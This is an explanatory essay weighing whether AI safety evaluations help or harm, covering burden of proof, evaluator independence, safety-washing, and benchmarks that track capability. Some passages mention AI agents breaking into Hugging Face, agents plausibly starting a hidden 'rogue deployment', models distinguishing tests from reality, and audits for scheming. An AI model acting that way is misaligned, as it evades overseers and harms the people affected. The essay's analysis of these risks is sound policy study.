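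The burden of proof matters most when a test is inconclusive. In a hypothetical trial, some novices attempt a dangerous laboratory task with a new model and others attempt it with only the internet. Everyone has agreed to call the model dangerous if it at least doubles the odds of success. The model multiplies the odds by 1.5 in the trial, but there were so few participants that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.8. Because that range includes figures both above and below 2, the company can release the model if evaluators must prove it dangerous, but not if the company must prove it safe.

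The burden of proof also affects which tests a company wants. With nine times as many participants and the same estimate, the plausible range would shrink to about 1.2 to 1.8, and the company could release the model under either rule. A company that must prove safety therefore has a reason to pay for the larger trial. If others must prove danger, the company has no such reason and may benefit from a small trial or weak elicitation.

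In earlier forum comments, Alfour argued that evaluators who fail to find what a model can do create "unwarranted confidence" that it is safe, while those who succeed are publicly helping to get more out of it. He expects them to miss a lot, because AI engineers will spend years finding better ways to use today's models, and evaluators would have to anticipate all of them. Evaluators can keep their methods secret so that others can't use them to get more out of models, but then outsiders can't check the results.

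Drug regulation is the usual example of requiring proof of safety. In 1962, after a public outcry over a drug disaster, the United States strengthened its rules to require manufacturers to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe before selling it. An inconclusive trial therefore keeps a drug off the market. The rule depends on a regulator who can refuse permission rather than on outside testers, since the manufacturer usually pays for the trials.

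The comparison with drugs is imperfect because drug companies know roughly what they must show. A drug has a stated use and dose, and a trial can compare patients who take it with patients who don't. A general AI model has no such list of uses. The 2023 forum post *Shifting the burden of proof*, which made much the same argument as Alfour, suggested that proving a model safe might require developers to understand almost completely how it makes decisions, but said that nobody had concrete answers yet about what would count as proof. If no developer can currently supply the proof, a rule that demands it is in practice a ban on new models of this kind. Alfour wants a ban on superintelligence, so this may not trouble him. But legislators who like the medical comparison because it sounds moderate may not realize that such a rule would be stricter than drug approval, which companies regularly obtain.

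A reader of the 2023 argument agreed that companies should bear the burden but objected to using the American drug regulator as the example for AI auditors. He wrote that the regulator has often refused medicines that were comparatively safe and highly effective, and that aviation would be a better example. If the true figure in the inconclusive trial above were 1.1, the company would likewise have to withhold a nearly harmless model, along with whatever good it might do.

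The main reply to Alfour's essay on this point came from a reader who said that the public already bears the burden of proof. In common-law countries, the reader argued, an activity is legal until somebody persuades legislators to restrict it, and evaluators did not create that arrangement. This is correct, but it does not answer Alfour's claim about what the law should be. Campaigners may have to persuade a parliament that AI is dangerous before it will pass a law under which companies must prove that it is safe. The reader made the same point using the history of medicine, where weaker laws prepared the way for the 1962 law. The reader also said that evaluations would be part of any adequate system for AI, and had a good deal of sympathy for a pause but little hope of getting one.

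Evaluations are useful whoever bears the burden of proof, since a company that had to prove safety would need tests to do it. Alfour's claim that evaluators have moved the burden is true only if their work has made people less inclined to demand proof from companies, which is possible. Another reader, who thought the essay overstated its case, worried that telling people a particular model can't yet cause a particular catastrophe makes them complacent, even if the statement is true.

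### Ties between evaluators and developers

Alfour also claims that evaluators are not independent, though they say they are. The companies decide whether and when evaluators get access to a model, and what they must keep secret. He does not allege bribery, and he says that taxpayers and charities pay for the tests, which the companies receive free. People in the field have told him that they can't publicly oppose the companies because they would lose their access. He also quotes an interview in which METR's chief executive said that she would not describe its work up to then as "actually providing meaningful oversight", partly because confidentiality agreements left METR without formal permission to raise an alarm.

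Alfour also points to the staff's ties to AI companies. METR's chief executive used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, senior people at the UK institute came from the same two companies, and two of Apollo's founders left for Goodfire, a start-up that studies the inner workings of models. He gives three reasons why these ties matter. People from the same culture tend to have the same blind spots and so test for the same things. Auditors with friends at a company want their judgements to look reasonable to those friends. And people who may later want a job at a company have a reason not to offend it. Alfour believes that outsiders take the evaluators' silence about extinction as neutral confirmation that the matter is not urgent. As evidence of that silence, he cites a search of their websites for "extinction", which found no uses on the UK institute's site, one on Apollo's and two on METR's.

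Readers criticised the essay's argument about staff most. One pointed out that financial regulators also hire from the firms they regulate, because few other people understand the business. Alfour had mentioned that the former head of safety at the American institute once shared a house with Anthropic's chief executive. Another reader called this innuendo, since it had been nine years earlier. Both wanted Alfour to criticise what evaluators had done instead of whom they knew. Alfour answered that evidence only has to make a conclusion more likely, and that outsiders have to rely on such signs because organisations hide much of what they do.

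He is right about evidence in general, but a shared house is very weak evidence about a particular audit. Such ties are stronger evidence about evaluators as a group. If nearly all of them trained at the same few companies, they may share a mistaken assumption without anyone having done a friend a favour. One reader therefore thought it would be very good to have at least one competent evaluator from outside this social circle. The reader who defended hiring from industry conceded that the fear of losing access was a much better criticism, which does not depend on anyone's friendships. NPR likewise found that evaluators face a "lopsided power dynamic" with the companies they assess.

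Leicht observes in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that evaluators also overlap heavily with organisations that lobby for AI safety policy, and that donors concerned about safety helped them survive their early years. He thinks this creates visible conflicts of interest and could become a political burden. A company that dislikes a result can say that campaigners produced it. Alfour, by contrast, suspects evaluators of being too close to the companies.

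### Deception, self-deception and honest tests used as publicity

An accusation of safety-washing can mean at least three things. A company may deliberately deceive the public, for example by hiding a bad result or choosing a test because it knows the model will pass. People may deceive themselves about the value of their own work. Or evaluators may run an honest test and describe it accurately, but somebody else uses it as publicity.

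Alfour's main complaint is that companies gain a reputation from tests that don't constrain them. He does not accuse METR or Apollo of falsifying results. He goes further when he writes that evaluators convey a false sense of independence, but they could do so sincerely. In the comments, he said that he doesn't much care about the moral intentions of AI companies because everybody is the hero of their own story.

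*What just happened?*, a forum essay about the alignment community, attributes self-deception to the difficulty of knowing what would have happened without a given project. People who want to believe in a project can always imagine that the world would be worse without it. The essay says this reasoning was especially common inside AI companies and helped people "deceive themselves and others" about their motives. Richard Ngo's *Twitter thread on AI safety evals* (2024) raised a milder worry, that much work on evaluations follows the pattern "Something must be done. This is something. Therefore this must be done." He added that evaluations are unusually easy to start working on, which can hide how hard they are to do well. He also expected model releases, demonstrations and warning shots to prompt more action than evaluations would.

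An accurate test result can become misleading publicity when someone presents it without saying what the test measured. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic itself explained this problem in November 2026. When the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". Anthropic's example was a test that counts how often a model refuses to answer questions about suicide. A model that refuses all of them gets an excellent score but gives no help to people who need it. Although the score would be accurate, an advertisement that called the model safe for people in crisis would be false.

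The remedies differ too. Investigators or whistleblowers can uncover a hidden result. An organisation that sincerely overrates its own work has nothing for them to expose, so it needs critics who don't share its assumptions. When the test itself is honest, evaluators could insist that companies quote its limits along with its result, though an evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill would find this hard.

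### Audit-washing and warnings as marketing

Critics outside the AI safety community have made related complaints, often without any interest in human extinction. People who study the algorithms used in hiring, credit or policing speak of "audit-washing" when a narrow or undemanding audit makes a harmful system look acceptable. For instance, an auditor might check whether a hiring program treats men and women alike but not whether it can tell good applicants from bad ones. Abdu and Jacobs's *The Standards Metaphor* (2026), an article in a Yale law journal, examines when it helps to think of AI evaluations as standards and when doing so obscures important policy decisions. Even if a test measures how much a model helps a novice, people still have to decide how much help is too much and who should make that decision.

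Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, made a similar criticism of a government plan. The Trump administration was considering a pre-release review of new models, designed with industry executives, that would not necessarily have stopped any model from being released. Hatheway argued that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. Her premise is very close to Alfour's, but her conclusion is nearly the opposite. She wants many more evaluators, at universities and non-profits with their own computers and stable funding, to test models before and after release and publish their findings. She also wants them to study privacy and the reliability of information, which security agencies tend to leave out of their reviews.

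Other commentators suspect that companies advertise their products by calling them dangerous. This is almost the reverse of greenwashing, such as Chevron's promotion of its butterfly preserve, which draws attention away from a product's harms. But companies can use both messages together, with warnings to persuade customers and investors that a model is powerful and safety tests to persuade them that it is under control. OpenAI's results for Astra could serve both purposes, because they showed that the model was highly skilled at hacking and also better behaved.

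Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) argued that the two companies stood to gain when their chief executives called for regulation and independent tests that September. They could gain political influence before the midterm elections, and money from investors before their expected stock-market listings, where looking like a cautious market leader would help. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the agency that talk of extinction distracts from present dangers, including military systems that already help to kill people. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had called for regulation for several years. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed out that OpenAI had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

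Max von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, sees a different commercial interest. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he says that OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper competitors. The article cites an estimate that models anyone can download, many of them Chinese, are only about four months behind the best closed American ones. Safety rules that were harder on these competitors would benefit the American companies. But von Thun thinks many of the companies' views about safety are "very genuinely held".

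A company can sincerely believe a warning and also profit from it, so we can infer little from the profit about whether the warning is true. We can judge the company's sincerity better by what it gives up. OpenAI's pause in training delayed its own products, whereas a speech to the United Nations requires almost no sacrifice. OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face, so the companies' claims about hacking don't depend on trust in their motives, though their claims about extinction still depend mostly on argument.

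## The view that the benefits outweigh the risks

Many supporters of evaluations accept much of the criticism, but they think it is more dangerous for developers and governments not to know what a model can do.

### Deciding with and without a test

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) makes this case in detail. Its 21 authors included academics and staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, companies whose own products would be tested. They start by observing that a general-purpose model picks up abilities in training that its developer neither intended nor foresaw. A company that trains a model to help with programming may also make it good at hacking, and can't tell from its own plans whether it has. They define extreme risks as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

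In their scheme, the developer uses test results to make decisions from before training until after release. It first tests smaller models to try to forecast what the large one will do. It then tests the large model at intervals during training, and a sufficiently worrying result should delay or pause the work until the developer has changed the training method or settled for a weaker model. Later results help it decide who may use the model, with what safeguards, and how well to protect it against theft. Tests continue after release because users find new ways to get more out of a model. Under the scheme, even use by a company's own engineers might require tests beforehand.

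They also propose a rule for interpreting the results. The developer should assume that somebody will misuse the model or that the model is misaligned, and ask whether its abilities would then be enough to cause extreme harm. If so, the developer should treat the model as highly dangerous and release it only with very strong safeguards and very strong evidence that it behaves as intended. This partly meets Alfour's demand that companies prove safety, but the requirement applies only if a test finds the abilities, so a company whose test misses them would not have to prove anything.

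The paper lists many of the dangers that critics stress, such as developers training on the test questions and people trusting the results too much. Published results may also attract money to new weapons programmes, and a company that learns it is behind may cut corners to catch up. Shevlane and colleagues warned that a badly run test of whether a model can spread by itself might let it do so. The break-in at Hugging Face three years later was a similar accident. To limit what rivals learn, the paper suggests that developers tell each other promptly about alignment problems but report dangerous abilities only when a model passes a high threshold. It calls evaluation necessary but not sufficient, and does not estimate whether the benefits exceed the dangers.

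### Thresholds for people who doubt the danger

Officials who think AI will never be very powerful have little reason to restrict it now. A rule with a capability threshold is easier for them to accept. They only have to agree that developers should take certain precautions if a test shows that a model can run a hacking campaign alone, even if they doubt that any model will soon be able to. Sceptics expect the rule never to apply, so they lose little by supporting it, while people who think the danger is close get precautions when it arrives. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much AI safety work, says in a call for research on better evaluations that such commitments are compatible with a range of beliefs about AI progress. Supporters add that people who correctly predict a test result gain some credibility.

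METR's work began with such a threshold. In an early talk, *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Barnes described a test of whether anyone could get a model, with extra training if necessary, to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A threshold this specific is harder to explain away than a vague term such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gave 80,000 Hours an example from a panel discussion in New York. The moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do, and seven or eight of the ten panellists expected it by 2030. But eight of the ten also thought AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When Cotra asked some of them about this, they switched to a weaker definition of AGI and said we more or less have it already.

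The argument still assumes that officials will do what they agreed to do. Applying a rule to a real model with customers and investors is harder than supporting it when the model is hypothetical. Some supporters also doubt that politicians can predict which result would change their minds, and one guessed that many tests do more to convince people in the technology industry than to convince politicians. There may also be no test good enough to trigger the rule. In the same call, Open Philanthropy warned that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role people expected them to play.

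### Christiano's estimate

Paul Christiano, who had earlier helped develop RLHF, has made the fullest attempt to weigh the benefits against the harm of speeding up capabilities. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023) defends publishing test tasks, results and descriptions of what AI agents do well or badly, even when this reveals small improvements in how to build them. Christiano helped start ARC Evals, which later became METR, and wrote the post at its request, but he spoke only for himself.

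He thinks people mainly get into trouble by underestimating models. Developers who do so will spend too little on security, and even cautious ones may wrongly assume that a model can't tell a test from the real world. Governments react to what AI can visibly do. He believes a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent, and his "wild guess" is that the benefits of sharing this information are five to ten times the harm from acceleration.

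Christiano argues that speeding up AI progress does less harm than it seems to, partly because progress now uses up easy improvements that developers would otherwise make later. For work on AI agents, he guesses that speeding up progress by one day now slows it by half a day later. He also guesses that a day of preparation will be worth at least twice as much once AI systems are very powerful, because researchers will be able to study the actual dangers and governments will be attentive. If it is worth exactly twice as much, the half day gained later makes up for the day lost now. But Christiano considers anything from 0 to 0.9 days plausible for the later slowdown. At 0 the whole day is lost, and at 0.9 the world comes out ahead by the equivalent of 0.8 of a present day. Nobody has measured either number, so the calculation mainly shows that acceleration can do less harm than its critics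 suppose.

He also argues that published tests mostly inform outsiders, because engineers who work with models every day already have a good sense of what they can do. The people trying hardest to speed up AI, he says, are already short of computing power and trained staff, which limits what extra enthusiasm can add. But he thinks governments do respond to clear evidence and to agreement among experts.

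Christiano also argued that agents might be an unusually safe kind of AI because they worked through steps that people could read, so speeding up their development might do little harm. Oliver Habryka disagreed in the comments on Christiano's post, because he expected companies to train agents by trial and error (reinforcement learning) on long, complicated tasks, which would make them hard to inspect. Reinforcement learning has since become prominent in training again, as the interviewer for 80,000 Hours remarked in 2026, which makes this part of Christiano's argument look weaker. Christiano's main conclusion doesn't depend on it, though. Habryka still thought that sharing the information was good overall, and Christiano agreed that readers could accept the case for understanding capabilities without accepting the case for agents.

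Later events support his point about underestimation. *It's Crunch Time* (The Cognitive Revolution, 2026) reports that Cotra made predictions about AI in January 2026 and by early March wrote that she had underestimated it again. If someone who studies the question for a living keeps guessing too low, legislators probably do too. This doesn't show whether better measurements would make them act.

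### Would developers run the tests anyway?

Defenders often add that companies would go on testing their models even if every safety researcher stopped, because they need to know what the models can do in order to sell them. On this view, testing would be left to people who weren't looking for dangers, and the companies would choose tests that helped their products and keep most of the results private. Defenders make the same argument about tests of how well a model can do AI research, which might seem to show developers exactly where to improve. They say that the leading companies already have private tests of this kind, so a public one mainly helps everybody else follow what is happening.

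A commenter on Christiano's post thought the most important question was what people would try anyway. The commenter's example was ChaosGPT, an AI agent that somebody built in 2023 and told to destroy humanity. If people are going to build such an agent soon after a model's release, it is better for evaluators to build a similar one first, carefully and in a closed environment. But if evaluators build a better version that nobody else would have tried, or build it much sooner than others would, they may just add to the danger. The commenter admitted that we often can't tell beforehand which of these is happening.

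The argument fails for a test that no developer would have made for commercial reasons, such as one that requires months of work by virologists. It also fails if publication gives a test to developers who could not have made it themselves. OpenAI may already have better hacking tasks than any outsider, but a small company training its first agent may not. Safety tests may also add to commercial tests instead of replacing them, in which case any help they give engineers is extra.

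The reader also mentioned a difficulty that arises when companies act on what they expect of each other. Three companies might each build a dangerous agent only because each expects the other two to build one. Each can then truthfully say that its own restraint would change nothing, although none of them would have built one if all three had agreed not to. The reader did not think ChaosGPT was such a case, because somebody was going to build it whatever the large companies did.

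The argument also limits how much credit evaluators can take. If a company would have run the same test and reacted the same way without them, the evaluators have neither sped up AI nor made it safer. Defenders therefore need to show that evaluators improve safety without affecting capabilities much. The most plausible way is by changing who learns the result. An AI company would eventually discover that its model was good at hacking, but without outside testers a government might not hear about it until much later. This defence works well for results that evaluators publish, but less well for those they must keep secret.

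### Cotra's survey

In 2023, Cotra wanted Open Philanthropy to invite researchers to measure what AI systems could do in the real world. She worried about the unilateralist's curse. When many people could each take a risky step, whoever takes it is likely to be the person who most overestimates its value, so it may happen even if nearly everyone else thinks it a mistake. To check whether she was overestimating the value of this work, she surveyed 47 fairly senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing the risk that AI destroys humanity. In her invitation, she said she expected the work to shorten the time until superhuman AI. She thought this harm was smaller than the benefit of convincing people that such AI was near, if it was, and of making precautions depend on what models can do.

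Thirty people replied. The main question asked whether the programme would be positive or negative, ignoring opportunity cost, meaning whatever else the money and effort could have achieved:

| Answer | People |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

"Positive" meant that respondents were as confident as they ever get about disputed questions of AI strategy. Their first reactions were less favourable. Sixteen liked the idea at once, 11 felt torn, and the other three either disliked it or had no strong reaction. Twenty-five rated themselves four or five out of five for having their own view instead of deferring to others.

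Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was torn about evaluations and concluded "No idea". He thought there was a good chance that they would miss the real problems and create a false sense of security. Even if evaluations found the problems, he saw no workable plan for what to do next. He expected people either to train models until the warning signs disappeared and then carry on, or to realise they were in deep trouble and slow down a great deal. He would therefore have preferred to put effort into immediate, strict limits on AI capabilities and into different ways of building AI. He wrote that evaluations could help set and enforce such limits, but he didn't expect that to be their main use.

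*Coordinated Pausing* offers one answer to Soares. It proposes that all leading developers pause certain kinds of research and development whenever one of them finds sufficiently dangerous abilities in a model, and resume only after they have studied the abilities and taken adequate precautions. Rivals would have to agree to this plan, however, and OpenAI's pauses in 2026 covered only its own models.

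Habryka also felt torn but leaned positive. He thought spending $5 million on training leading models in a wide variety of game environments would be bad, because it would help make AI more agentic (better at pursuing goals by itself). He thought smaller projects that gave existing models some extra training for less than $1 million were probably good on balance. He was more confident that slowing AI down is good and that people should talk openly about the risk of extinction.

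The survey is good evidence that Cotra was not acting against her colleagues' wishes. Seventeen people did not reply, but even if all of them had been opposed, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favour. The choice of the 47 matters more than the missing replies. Cotra tried to include academics, company employees, policy specialists and people from Soares's institute, and she invited respondents to name groups she had missed, but none did. However, she worked for the funder, chose the sample and stated her own opinion in the invitation. Some respondents probably hoped for grants from Open Philanthropy. Christiano, one of the 30 who replied, was her husband and ran the parent organisation of ARC Evals, which she barred from applying because of the marriage. The survey also deliberately left out people whose main concern is some other harm from AI.

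Cotra's survey reasonably left out opportunity cost, since she wanted to know whether to abandon a harmful project. But this means it can't rebut Alfour's complaint that evaluations take effort away from passing laws. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, chose "Positive" but put the chance that Cotra had something better to do with her time at about 50%. Habryka's answer is likewise consistent with his later criticism of the field's reliance on evaluations. The respondents were also judging one programme for measuring capabilities, so their answers provide little evidence about alignment audits or control.

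Open Philanthropy went ahead with the grants. METR now lists Cotra among its technical staff, so she has not turned against this kind of work. 80,000 Hours recorded her in 2026 asking for more evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research. She welcomed a METR trial that unexpectedly found software developers worked more slowly with AI, though she did not expect that result to last. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* named her one of three experts due to address senators that September.

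### Apollo's conditions, and what has happened to them

Defenders of audits also argue that they let developers learn from mistakes. If auditors can detect misalignment before a powerful model is in use, developers can try an alignment method, see it fail under safe conditions and try another, instead of having to get alignment right the first time. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) describes this as turning a "single-shot" problem into a "many-shot" one. An audit can be useful without finding every fault. Apollo also hoped that audits would delay some models, giving safety researchers more time, and that outside auditors who saw several companies' models could notice when a company was careless.

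Apollo was unusually open about what has to be true for this to work. Besides laws that require audits and action on their results, it listed six conditions:

- Researchers can align advanced AI by studying and improving systems like today's.
- Audits are not so slow or expensive that companies avoid them.
- Developers can train a model safely before anyone audits it.
- Only a few organisations can build the most powerful models.
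- Researchers get much better at understanding what happens inside a model.
- Developers do not train their models to pass the audits.

If these assumptions are wrong, Apollo wrote, auditing may be a poor use of talent, or its strategy will have to change considerably.

The condition about safe training has since faced the most visible challenge. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, as saying in July that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". He expected a clever misaligned model to do damage during training or internal tests, in which case even a good audit just before release would come too late. In September, Apollo Research argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.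 It now says that meaningful outside testing requires embedded evaluators, outsiders who work with a developer over a long period and have the same access as its employees. Also in September, Hobbhahn told the United States Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse.

Apollo Research said in May 2026 that its research had moved from evaluations for scheming to a "Science of Scheming", which studies how training produces the behaviour. This changes its method more than its view on whether to test. It also wants outsiders to assess training runs, because they can examine confidential details and publish only their conclusion. It concedes that this works only if it becomes normal practice, not an arrangement with one cooperative company. Apollo has a stake in the proposal, since it would presumably do some of the work.

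METR has also turned to studying how AI companies use their models internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and some unpublished information. METR concluded that AI agents at these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. This is close to what Shevlane and colleagues had hoped for, since outsiders examined internal deployment and published a worrying result. METR's earlier *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) said that all its main lines of work would directly inform how companies manage risk and governments track it.

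Defenders count greater investment in AI as a benefit of audits, though critics see it as a cost. Apollo Research wrote in 2023 that effective audits make AI a less risky investment, which may attract more money and spread AI's benefits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a detailed proposal for regular outside audits, likewise says they would allow "more confident investment in and deployment of" the most advanced AI. Whether this usefulness channel is a benefit depends largely on whether the audits find the dangerous models.

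## Whether the tests and tools themselves make models more capable

Of the ways evaluation work might speed up capabilities, the spread of knowledge is the easiest to check, because much of what evaluators produce is public. Developers can use a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them) as a training target, either by training on similar tasks or by keeping whichever version of a model scores best. Evaluators who try to elicit a model's full ability may find a better way to run it, which others can copy. An audit may find a fault that also annoys customers, so repairing it improves the product. Investors may give a company more money because of a high published score.

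### How closely safety scores follow general ability

Ren and colleagues studied whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. They collected results on 12 capability benchmarks for 27 base models, which have only learned to continue text, and 26 chat models, which have had further training as assistants. They analysed the two groups separately.

To give each model a single capability score, they first rescaled the results on each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these results that varies most across models. With only two benchmarks, if models that did well on one tended to do well on the other, both weights would be 1/√2. A model 1 standard deviation above average on one benchmark and 0.6 above on the other would then score (1 + 0.6)/√2, or about 1.13. With all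 12 benchmarks, this score accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models and 78.3% among the base models.

They next compared the capability scores with safety scores using Spearman's correlation, which depends only on how the two scores rank the models. Here are five invented models:

| Model | Capability score | Honesty score | Capability rank | Honesty rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
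| A | −3.0 | 40% | 1 | 1 |
| B | −1.0 | 55% | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0.0 | 50% | 3 | 2 |
| D | 1.5 | 70% | 4 | 4 |
| E | 2.5 | 80% | 5 | 5 |

When no two models tie, the correlation is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. Only B's and C's two ranks differ, by one place each, so S is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, or 90%. If the honesty ranking had been the exact reverse of the capability ranking, the correlation would have been −100%.

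The real correlations for chat models varied widely. A higher score always means a safer model:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
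| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ruthless behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

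For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. TruthfulQA therefore tracked general ability at least as closely as a typical capability benchmark did. Ren and colleagues counted any correlation below 40% as low, and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track ability. They also found that the correlation depends on the metric. One measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, and another had a 20.1% correlation.

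### Why the correlation does not settle the charge

Benchmark scores can correlate closely with ability even if the benchmark has not improved any model. More computing power and data make a model better at both mathematics and rejecting misconceptions. Across 26 models, TruthfulQA scores had a correlation of 83.1% with the computing power used to train them. A new truthfulness test given to the same models might well show a similar correlation, even though it could not have influenced them because they already existed.

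A benchmark with a low correlation may still speed up capabilities. For example, a jailbreak test that helps a developer fix its safeguards may do so through the usefulness channel, even if the model's general ability doesn't change.

These correlations are better evidence for the charge of safety-washing. A company can train a larger model, watch its TruthfulQA score rise and announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues complain that Google DeepMind presented one part of a bias benchmark as a safety measure, although that part had a 76.8% correlation with ability and the benchmark's creators had included it only for comparison. Capability evaluations such as hacking tests, by contrast, should correlate with ability because they are meant to measure it. WMDP is also a capability evaluation, but its correlation is strongly negative because models score higher when they know less.

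Ren and colleagues also say that benchmarks influence where researchers put their effort and money, since a benchmark acts as an implicit competition. This influence would more directly support the charge that evaluation work speeds up capabilities, but their correlations do not test whether it exists.

The closest thing to a later replication is *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which ran up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. In one of these, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' work and decides which are unsafe. When recognising safe and unsafe records earned equal credit, R-Judge results had a correlation of 0.71 with a test of general knowledge. When only the safe records counted, the correlation was 0.16, although it had been 0.85 for the first nine models. A trade-off between R-Judge and another benchmark also disappeared as the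 researchers added models, with a correlation of −0.64 for seven models and 0.02 for 18.

This confirms that the metric matters and is a reason not to read much into the smaller correlations in Ren and colleagues' study. With 26 unrelated models, chance alone would produce a correlation of at least 39%, positive or negative, about one time in twenty. The jailbreak result is therefore hard to distinguish from zero, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the results above 75%.

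R-Judge also shows that training for a benchmark need not make a model more capable or safer. Its usual score rewards finding unsafe records but gives no direct credit for recognising safe ones. A program that called every record unsafe would beat five of the 21 models that gave usable answers.

### Open Philanthropy's benchmark grants

Open Philanthropy's late-2023 call for proposals, which followed Cotra's survey, led to $25 million in grants for benchmarks of AI agents. The call excluded proposals to design better agents. But every project had to try its tasks on at least one agent, and Open Philanthropy accepted that some projects might improve agents incidentally. *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, the slides for the call, suggests that researchers could sometimes reduce the risk of speeding up AI by not releasing a benchmark.

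Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks to use tasks from real jobs, with the hardest tasks taking an expert hours. It also wanted scores to rise gradually as agents improve, for example through partial credit. These qualities help a benchmark give early warning, but they also make it good for training models. A model learns little by trial and error if it fails every attempt and gets no credit for coming closer.

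Two of the grants drew criticism because they went to professors who also build agents. Princeton University received $1,045,620 for a software engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan, who describes his goal as building intelligent agents. Carnegie Mellon University received $547,452 for a benchmark of web-based office and engineering tasks led by Graham Neubig, a co-founder of All Hands AI, which was developing an open-source programming agent. Together the two grants made up about 6% of the $25 million.

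Both grants paid for benchmarks, so the complaint is about side effects. The money might free the professors to do more work on agents, or they might write the tests that agent builders find most useful. One person replied that funders can at least tell whether somebody has delivered a good benchmark, which is harder with most research. He or she added the familiar defence that developers would otherwise have used some other target. But Open Philanthropy had justified the call by saying that almost no existing benchmark measured such abilities. If so, developers had few good substitutes, and the new benchmarks could have given them a target as well as providing a warning about those abilities.

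### SWE-bench, from release to abandonment

Narasimhan had already helped create *SWE-bench*, the best-known benchmark for programming agents (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). It contains 2,294 problems that users had reported in 12 popular open-source programs and that programmers had since fixed. A model gets the report and the program's code and must write a fix that passes the program's own tests. The best model at the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems. The original benchmark came before the grants, so Open Philanthropy did not pay for it.

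Jimenez and colleagues wrote that progress on SWE-bench would be a step towards models that are "more practical, intelligent, and autonomous", and did not present it as safety work. They also published 19,000 similar problems from other programs for training. They trained two models on these problems, but the better one solved only 0.7% of SWE-bench.

The study shows how engineers can learn from a test. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 exactly the files that the human programmers had changed, it solved 4.8% of the problems. When they also hid most of the irrelevant code in those files, it solved 5.9%. Since the model was the same, much of the difficulty lay in finding the right code. Nobody can run an agent this way in practice, because it requires knowing in advance which code has to change. But people who build agents could see from the result that better search might help a lot.

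OpenAI then made the benchmark more reliable by having software engineers check 1,699 of the problems. In August 2024 it published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), scores on this version became standard in announcements of new models. OpenAI also says that tracking such progress is an important part of its Preparedness Framework. A benchmark that academics had built to advance programming agents was therefore also useful for tracking a possible danger.

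In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the company examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve reliably. It found serious defects in 59.4% of them. Some tests, for example, accepted a fix only if the programmer gave a new function a name that the problem description never mentioned. The defective problems made up about 16% of the whole set, so a perfect programmer who could not guess such details would have scored about 84%, not far above the best models.

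OpenAI also found signs that models had seen the answers in training. Its GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. While solving one of them, the model referred in its written reasoning to a feature that the programmers had added later. OpenAI then had another model question systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could recall details of some of the original problems or fixes. This does not prove that anyone trained on SWE-bench deliberately, because the problems come from public code that developers use for training anyway. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now rates the benchmark as flawed on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

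OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. OpenAI reported that the best models' scores on the benchmark's public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Such a rapid rise could mean that models became much better at programming, that developers targeted the new benchmark, or both.

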